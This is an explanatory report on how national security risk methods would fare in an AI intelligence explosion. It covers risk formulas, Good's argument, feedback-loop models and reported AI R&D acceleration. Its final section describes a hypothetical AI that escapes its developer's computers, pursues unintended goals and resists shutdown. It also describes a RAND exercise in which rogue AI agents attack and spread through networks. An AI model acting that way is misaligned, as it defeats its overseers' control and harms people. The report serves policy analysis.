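# National security planning and strategic risk in an AI intelligence explosion

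## What is security planning built on, and what is an intelligence explosion?

In national security planning, governments estimate who might harm the state, decide which dangers matter most, and buy protection years before they expect to need it. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up AI research, compressing years of progress into months or less. Planning is an old administrative practice with its own manuals, budgets and staff colleges. The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from around 1960, when a statistician speculated about it. It matters to planners because they count on having time to watch a rival, build a weapon, or learn from a defence that failed. Whether their methods would still work if a decade of technical change arrived within one budget cycle depends largely on what those methods are.

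### The vocabulary of protection

Security science is the applied discipline that assesses threats, vulnerabilities and losses and designs protection against deliberate harm. It differs from safety engineering because an attacker, unlike a flood, can study the defences first. *Security Science* (Smith and Brooks, 2012) tried to gather the field's scattered practices into one body of knowledge. It held that an academic discipline has an organised body of knowledge and theories that predict outcomes, and it called security an "emerging" discipline because security did not yet meet that standard. *Corporate Security* (Brooks, 2012) added that corporate security, unlike medicine or engineering, still had no agreed definition, and that the meaning of "security" shifts with the setting. The methods described below are therefore closer to shared working practices than to a tested theory.

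In security planning, a threat is a person or organisation with both the intent and the capability to do damage. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, require both in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), so neither a hostile group without weapons nor a well-armed friend is a threat. Standards Australia (2025), the national standards body, uses the same two headings for threat actors in its handbook on security risk.

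Criticality measures how badly losing an asset would harm its owner. A hospital's backup generator is more critical than the barrier in its car park. The Australian Department of Defence's *Security Risk Management Workshop resource guide* (2023) includes an asset register and a scheme for rating criticality, alongside material on threat and vulnerability.

Vulnerability is any physical, technical, organisational or cultural condition of the target that would let an attack do damage. RAND uses an engineering analogy in which the threat is a load and the vulnerability is the structure's capacity to bear it. In RAND's example, a car bomb is more likely to cause serious damage at a hotel than at a fortified base, even if both are equally likely to be attacked.

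Protection usually comes in layers, which practitioners call defence in depth. *Intrusion Detection Systems in physical security* (Brooks, 2022) lists the functions of these layers as deterring, detecting, delaying and responding. At a warehouse, a lit fence deters most thieves, a sensor detects those who climb it, and a steel door delays them until guards arrive. The door has to hold until then, so the designer needs a fair idea of the tools and skill an intruder will bring.

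### From three questions to a number

The definition of risk that underlies much of this work came from nuclear safety and engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They wrote the answer as a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole set of rows:

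R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can sort the rows by severity, add up the probabilities starting with the worst, and plot the chance of at least a given amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick called the result a risk curve. They preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, rather than use the common shorthand of probability *times* consequence, because a single product makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance.

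Kaplan and Garrick use probability to measure a state of knowledge, and frequency to describe the outcome of repeated trials. This distinction lets an analyst assign a probability to something that has never happened. It also makes risk relative to the observer. They give the example of a Los Angeles case in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

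Critics of a well-known reactor safety study had complained that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the worrying ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a row to the table, numbered N + 1, for everything else. The analyst must then give that row a probability from whatever evidence exists, including the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. Kaplan and Garrick admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but defended it as "a little bit more than a trick" because it turns a worry into a question that an analyst can try to answer.

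Security practitioners often compress the table into a product all the same. The threat-vulnerability-consequence formula is the rule that security risk equals the chance of attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the loss. The RAND authors define each factor as a probability or an average. If A is the event that an attack takes place and D the event that it does damage, if the vertical bar means "given that", and if E stands for the expected, or average, amount, their formula is:

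Risk = P(A) × P(D | A) × E(loss | A and D)

The calculation covers one target, one kind of attack, one kind of damage and one period of time. Suppose a government estimates a 2 per cent chance that saboteurs will bomb a particular electricity substation next year, a 25 per cent chance that the attack would succeed, and a loss of €400 million if it did. The risk is 0.02 × 0.25 × €400 million, or €2 million a year. If thicker walls would cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the risk would fall to €800,000 a year. The walls are worth buying for less than €1.2 million a year, provided that the saboteurs do not pick another substation instead.

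Part of the formula's appeal is that each factor suggests a kind of defence. Intelligence work and action against the attackers lower the threat, surveillance and stronger structures lower vulnerability, and emergency preparation lowers the consequences. But threat is harder to estimate than the other two factors. Engineers can model how a wall fails or how a gas cloud spreads, whereas the chance of attack depends on somebody's plans. The RAND researchers thought that intelligence, history and expert opinion together supported only crude estimates of it. In *Sources of security risk information*, de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2025) likewise observe that exact historical information about malicious acts is often missing. In *Security risk management*, Brooks (2011) identifies applying probabilities to an antagonist as a problem in itself.

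### Strategic risk, forces and budgets

Strategic risk is the risk of losses large enough to change a state's survival, independence or place among other states. A blockade that forces a government to accept a rival's terms qualifies, but the destruction of one substation does not. The same three questions apply at this scale, but the data are much thinner because no state has been conquered often enough to estimate the odds from its own history.

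Military staffs often use scores where they lack probabilities. Under the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, which the US Joint Staff first issued in 2016, officers judge the probability and the consequence of a harmful event. For terrorism, one part of the Defense Department scores each from 1 to 4, multiplies the two scores, and sorts the results into four levels from low to high. The bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000 is an example of a consequence score of 1, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 are an example of a 3. A score of 4 is for threats to the country's existence, such as a very large attack with weapons of mass destruction.

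An invented case shows how such a judgement leads to a budget. A state fears that its neighbour may seize an outlying island. Analysts count the neighbour's landing craft, infer its intentions from speeches, exercises and intercepted messages, and project both forward five or ten years. Planners write scenarios and test the existing forces against each one to find the shortfalls. Ministers choose among mines and missiles that would wreck a landing, a promise to retaliate, an alliance, or stockpiles that would let the country absorb the blow. Officials then turn the choice into a programme that sets the number of ships, the budget and the delivery date. The state may therefore buy a ship that serves for thirty years based on a guess about the neighbour's fleet ten years ahead.

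Security spending does the most good where it reduces risk the most, which may not be where the risk is greatest. RAND researchers examined this problem in 2005 for American grants to cities. Even if New York faces more terrorism than Des Moines, Iowa, an extra dollar could achieve more in Des Moines, either because New York has already bought the cheap improvements or because terrorists shift to softer targets. The methods and data needed to make that comparison properly did not exist at the time, so the researchers settled for dividing money roughly in proportion to risk as the next best rule.

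Deterrence is preventing an action by convincing an adversary that it would fail or bring them too much harm. Mines around the island discourage a landing by making it likely to fail, while a credible promise to bomb the neighbour's ports threatens harm even if the landing succeeds. Deterrence reduces the first factor in the formula, the chance of attack. Unlike a wall, it depends on what the adversary believes. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis traced its effect to perceptions of how much harm the other side can inflict and how likely it is to do so. If the two sides hold different beliefs about either, deterrence can fail to work as intended. They may even disagree about what counts as harm, since what one side intends as punishment is occasionally something the other wants.

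### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already had the central idea that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. Good thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

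Three years later, Good (1962) gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good suggested that the hard part might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed it could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of a baby Newton for a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science ever had, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

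The essay also reflects Cold War politics. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, Good expected the machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which would be a possible route to world government. Good's guess for the date was 1978. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that there was none.

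People still quote the account of an intelligence explosion in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition, though an article on Gizmodo includes it. Good nevertheless opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. In another passage, which the quotation site organism.earth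 reproduces, Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

Nobody built such a machine by the predicted dates, but this doesn't refute Good's argument, which contains no dates. It also has no figures for how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long the next would take to build. If the gains shrink quickly or the building takes years, the same logic leads to steady progress instead of an explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, counts a loop in which AI improves AI as an intelligence explosion only if progress becomes very fast. Judging whether it would requires evidence about AI research.

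Two further terms describe levels of ability that such a process might reach. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. The loop could start before AI reaches either level. Forethought's central example of a software loop is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading AI companies, and a system might do that work very well but still be poor at other tasks, such as diplomacy.

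### Six assumptions in current planning

The methods described above rely on assumptions about adversaries, time and loss. We inferred the list below from how the methods work, and none of the cited works sets it out in this form.

1. Adversaries think at a human level. The designer who matches a steel door to a burglar's tools, and the analyst who lists the ways into a building, both expect opponents whose ingenuity falls within the range that people know from other people.

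2. The past is a guide to frequency. Estimates of the chance of attack draw on records of earlier attacks and on the experience of people who studied them.

3. Technology changes more slowly than defence programmes. A government that orders a ship for delivery in ten years expects it to be useful against the weapons it will meet then.

4. States can recover from their losses. An expected loss of €2 million a year is an average over good years and bad ones, and it guides spending sensibly if the state is still there after the bad ones.

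5. Adversaries understand threats of retaliation. Deterrence requires an opponent who notices the threat, believes it, and regards the promised harm as harm.

6. The state can see the danger coming. Planners rely on strategic warning, which means notice of a major threat early enough for leaders to act on it. A rival's shipyards and test ranges have usually been the places to look.

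## How could AI progress suddenly accelerate, and how far has it?

Good's argument did not specify how soon each machine would lead to the next. AI companies have since published relevant figures, and in 2026 one company let outside evaluators examine its internal data.

### The feedback loop

AI research runs in a cycle. A team thinks of a change to a training method, writes the code, runs the experiment on a cluster of chips, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Changes that work go into the next model. If AI systems take over some of these steps, the cycle runs faster, or more cycles run in parallel. The next model is then better at the same steps, the company puts it to work almost immediately, and the cycle speeds up again.

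Because AI systems can be copied, automating AI research would add researchers as well as better tools. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as it does today, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, that automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much.

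Other technologies have fed back into their own development. Faster computer chips, for example, run the software that engineers use to design chips. But people still did most of the design work, so each gain sped up only part of it. Observers disagree about whether AI is different. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes one camp that sees the early stages of Good's loop and another that sees something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

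Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the adjustments developers make to a model after its main training. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that each chip does more. In the chip production loop, robots mine materials and build and run factories to produce more chips. Forethought expects the loops to start in that order and then run together, which gives three types of intelligence explosion.

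| Type of explosion | Loops it needs | Main delay | Odds that progress accelerates | Countries favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to print a new stock of chips | About 75% | United States, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
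| Full-stack | All three | Years to build a chip factory | About 90% | Countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states |

The odds are Forethought's judgements from March 2025. They apply once AI does all the work in the relevant loops, and they leave out regulation and war. A software explosion would be the most sudden and would concentrate power the most, among those who own the leading algorithms and the chips to run them. If software improvements alone couldn't sustain an explosion, countries that make chips or can build factories quickly would matter more, so a state that trails in software today could still lead in a full-stack explosion.

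### When a loop gathers speed

Each improvement in AI helps researchers find the next one, but they tend to find the easy improvements first. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare these two effects using r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability here means roughly how much useful work the software can do with a fixed stock of chips.

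Take a simple case in which AI does all the research and effort grows in proportion to capability. Parallel research has no diminishing returns, so a thousand AI researchers get a thousand times as much done as one. The first doubling of capability takes six months. Every further doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

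At r = 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much work as the last but takes only about 0.71 times as long. The doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. At r = 1, the extra workers offset the extra work, and every doubling takes six months. At r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the last and takes twice as long, so the intervals are 6, 12 and 24 months and progress slows.

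Taken literally, the r = 2 case gives infinite capability in 20 months, which is impossible. The fourth doubling would take less time than developers now need to train a leading model. Software progress is also limited because a given chip performs only so many operations a second, and any task needs some minimum number of them. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, or roughly 43 doublings, before reaching effective physical limits. The doublings would therefore stop, but perhaps not early enough to reassure a planner, since ten of them multiply capability by about a thousand and take just under 20 months in this idealised case.

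A low r also does not rule out a dangerous burst. Suppose that r is 0.5 but full automation initially makes research ten times faster, so that the first doubling takes 0.6 months instead of six. The next three doublings take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 months. Capability therefore grows sixteenfold in nine months, even though progress slows throughout.

Researchers estimate r from the history of AI and related fields. Forethought cites a range of 0.8 to 3.5 from the research organisation Epoch AI, and an adjusted estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues use work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

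These numbers are less certain than they look. In the six-month example, the series sums to about 21 months if r is 1.9 and about 55 months if r is 1.2, and there is no acceleration if r is 0.4. Eth and Davidson measure past effort by the number of human researchers in a field. If those researchers also had more computing power each year, some of the progress credited to them came from that computing power. Davidson also co-wrote the Forethought report and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so their broad agreement on r is not independent confirmation.

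### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues collected AI companies' own accounts of how much research AI already does. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The paper also proposes regularly publishing figures on how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

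OpenAI reported that nearly all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents that can run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI was reporting by September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Google said it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation. OpenAI also disclosed that its GPT-6 model cannot solve some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced people solve in hours or days.

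AI doing a larger share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a July note, the evaluation group METR (2026) listed reasons why research might have gained much less. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. Much of the extra code may also be low-stakes work that nobody would have written before, worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code.

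The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to reading Anthropic's chart as a step towards superintelligence. Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and starting a runaway loop are different things, and that none guarantees the next. In ordinary software, for example, many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan also points out that the top level of Anthropic's automation scale is still at 0 per cent. Anthropic itself said in June that AI could not yet design and build its own successor.

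### An outside look at Anthropic's pace

The best evidence on speed, rather than workload, comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

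METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as making a program pass its tests, have a clear goal and a checkable answer. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

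The result depends on the method and on which models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but the unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. The tests are also becoming less informative as models approach the top scores, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

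Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The published evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence METR's staff saw, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

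METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors helped to start it in late 2025. It is confident that the cause is not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent on its index in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason step by step. AI wrote little of the leading companies' code then, so a new method can nearly double the pace of progress without any feedback loop.

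Tadepalli (2026) raises a different doubt in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers become more productive has reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up research. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, while doubling both multiplies it by 2. By this calculation, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. However, Tadepalli infers the growth in chips from Anthropic's incentives, and AI would still be the reason the company bought them.

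The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, draws a more dramatic conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that capability depends on training compute as well as research, so for capability to improve twice as fast without extra growth in training compute, research has to progress perhaps two to three times as fast. Research in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Diminishing returns raise the requirement over time, and Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra's estimate would be lower if Anthropic had also increased its experiments faster than before, as Tadepalli supposes.

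Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerating AI progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

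Anthropic wrote in a securities filing at the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Security planners should therefore treat the announcement as a forecast by the people with the best view of the next models, not as a measurement. Cotra, however, thinks the observed pace already qualifies.

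### Choosing the right experiment

Writing code faster helps only if somebody knows which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from coding. The AI under test described an experiment in words, a second AI wrote and ran the code and reported the result, and the first AI decided what to try next. The second AI was the same in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks resembled work at leading companies, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

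Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same tasks under the same limits, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about one-thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

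Although models now reach a good result much sooner on the same test, the quality of their final answers is not improving any faster. It has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, regardless of how much computing power the models used. The tasks also have clear scores and quick feedback, and the models did not have to decide which problem was worth solving.

Jaffe and Sherburn fed the faster trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's estimate of the probability that better experiment choice alone would produce a runaway loop rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that eight small tasks represent research at the largest scale and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

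### What could hold the loop back

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. According to Chan and colleagues, limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can often predict from very small trials how a method will work at large scale, but some methods work only at small scale.

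Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18. Choosing better experiments, a skill TasteVal measures, gets more progress from the same chips. Under Tadepalli's formula, a thousandfold increase in labour with a fixed stock of chips would speed up software progress about 45 times. The fixed supply of chips would be a severe bottleneck, but progress would still be extraordinarily fast. The formula assumes, though, that more labour can always make up for missing chips to some degree, and it is not based on data from a workforce a thousand times larger.

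Training a leading model also takes time, often three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient methods shorten the main training. Chan and colleagues do not know how far either approach can go.

A harder objection is that the work AI cannot do will limit how much research speeds up. If AI did 90 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed, the project would finish only ten times sooner. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, and expects people to keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people points at which to check what AI is doing. METR's findings lend the objection some support for now, since AI could not yet make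 highly significant contributions, entirely by itself, to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

Tasks that are hard to automate may not prevent an explosion, because the human share of research work may keep shrinking. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how automating research tasks offsets diminishing returns and lets advances in one field raise productivity in others. Chan and colleagues cite modelling of both software and hardware in which fast enough automation can set off an explosion even if some tasks resist it. They acknowledge that they have no data on which tasks will resist automation, so the argument shows little more than that an explosion is possible.

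Diminishing returns are the best-documented obstacle. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken far more researchers over time. AI research can overcome this effect only while r stays above 1, and r might fall as the easier discoveries run out. Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In programming and mathematics, models can generate their own attempts and learn from those that pass a check. In biology, checking often requires a laboratory, so an acceleration could be much stronger in some fields than in others. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

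METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, the part that would help most to settle this argument.

### From a faster pace to a runaway loop

AI researchers disagree about where automating their own work would lead. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and from several universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer, but their predictions diverged after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Of the 20 who gave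 a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep such systems for internal use.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants, so this was not a representative sample of the profession. People who take the subject seriously were probably also more likely to agree to an interview. Company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe that their work will transform the world.

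The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, and some forecasters have since revised their expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate of the total acceleration is well above that, though AI may have caused only part of that acceleration.

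But we cannot tell from a doubled pace whether r is above or below 1. The r in the worked example applies when AI does all the research, and by Anthropic's own measure, AI did about a quarter of the company's research work in August with only high-level supervision. As that share rises, research should speed up whatever the value of r. The value would matter visibly only later, when people had little work left to hand over. The pace would then keep rising if r were above 1, even if the companies stopped adding chips, but would peak and then decline if r were below 1.

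Companies could reduce the uncertainty sooner by disclosing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report this. For now, planners have good reason to expect faster progress on well-specified tasks than in 2024 and 2025, but they have no measurement they can use to predict whether the pace will level off.

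## Which threats would fall outside current security doctrine?

Nobody yet knows whether AI research will keep accelerating, but a government can still ask what dangers a fast acceleration would bring and whether its security doctrine covers them. Doctrine means the working assumptions about who threatens the state and how to stop them. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to consider what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

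Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's research on global and emerging risks, based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. They identify five hard problems that AGI would create: decisive weapons that emerge suddenly, shifts in the sources of national power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act independently, and instability while countries race to build AGI. Mitre proposed judging the next US National Defense Strategy by how well it deals with all five. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian institute CIGI, also urges governments to prepare for the possibility that AGI or superintelligence arrives within five years.

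### Weapons, national power and lone attackers

RAND uses "wonder weapon" to mean a weapon that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Its example is an AI system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that a single cyberattack leaves the enemy unable to respond with one of its own. This undermines deterrence by retaliation, which works only if the victim can still retaliate. However, the attack in RAND's example disables only a cyber response. A country with nuclear missiles at sea could still retaliate by other means, so the cyberattack alone would not be enough to dictate terms to it.

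AI could also change the balance of power without producing a decisive weapon. Mitre points out that in military history, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If armed forces use AGI widely, it could change whether hiding is easier than finding, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise decisions. For example, a fleet of submarines is much less useful if a rival's AI can pick out their sounds from ocean noise. OpenAI similarly argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Planners who compare countries by counting ships and aircraft could miss such a change.

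They could also underestimate how quickly a small economic lead might grow. In MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, there is a simple calculation for two economies on the same path, one of them slightly ahead. Suppose that growth itself keeps speeding up, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and that country A is one unit of time ahead of country B. Then:

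A's size ÷ B's size = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

A's economy is about 20 times as large as B's at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. The formula is only an illustration, and it assumes that B cannot copy A's methods. Factors other than growth would also matter. In RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), the political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that the countries best able to handle AI's social shocks may do best.

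RAND's third problem concerns people who want to cause mass deaths but don't know how. Mitre calls an AI system that explains each step to them and puts it in context a "malicious mentor". A person needs both intent and capability to be a threat, and few people have both. If, to use invented figures, one person in 10 million wants to cause mass deaths and, independently, one in 10,000 has the skills, then among 8 billion people 800 have the intent but on average only 0.08 have both. If AI gives one person in 100 the skills, that average rises to 8. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a mass-casualty weapon is very different from building it, though AI agents may also help with some of the practical work. Security services that watch known organisations would have trouble spotting eight people with no record and no accomplices.

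The fifth problem is the race to AGI. Mitre warns that leaders' beliefs about how close a rival is to AGI could matter as much as the technology. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider it dangerous for leaders to expect that whoever reaches AGI first will keep an overwhelming lead. Planners cannot learn what a rival's leaders fear from an inventory of its weapons.

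### How solving one problem can worsen another

According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre has also stressed that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. A government trying to solve the first problem, a rival's wonder weapon, may hurry to build its own. The rival sees this and speeds up, which worsens the fourth and fifth problems and leaves both sides less time to check whether their systems will obey them.

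Access to the best models poses a similar dilemma. An army that wants to adopt AI widely needs thousands of units, contractors and allies to use it, but every extra user is another way for it to leak to criminals or terrorists. Keeping the models in a few guarded data centres reduces that risk, but gives great power to whoever runs the data centres. Surveillance has a similar drawback. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that AI surveillance could help catch a bioterrorist or expose a coup plot, but could also help an authoritarian government find its critics. A ministry that gives each problem to a separate office, with its own budget and targets, is likely to overlook these trade-offs.

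### An adversary that is neither a state nor a person

The planners' definition of a threat covers only people and organisations. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, observes that humans have always designed and controlled organised violence, even as weapons have changed. RAND's fourth problem would end that human control. Mitre imagines an AI system with advanced programming skills that escapes its developer's computers, pursues goals its developers never intended and, in the extreme case, resists being switched off.

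*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which players took the roles of the US president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and their aims were unknown.

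The players' preferred response depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war that called for forestalling China around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. A government cannot mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so misidentifying the attacker could rule out the right response.

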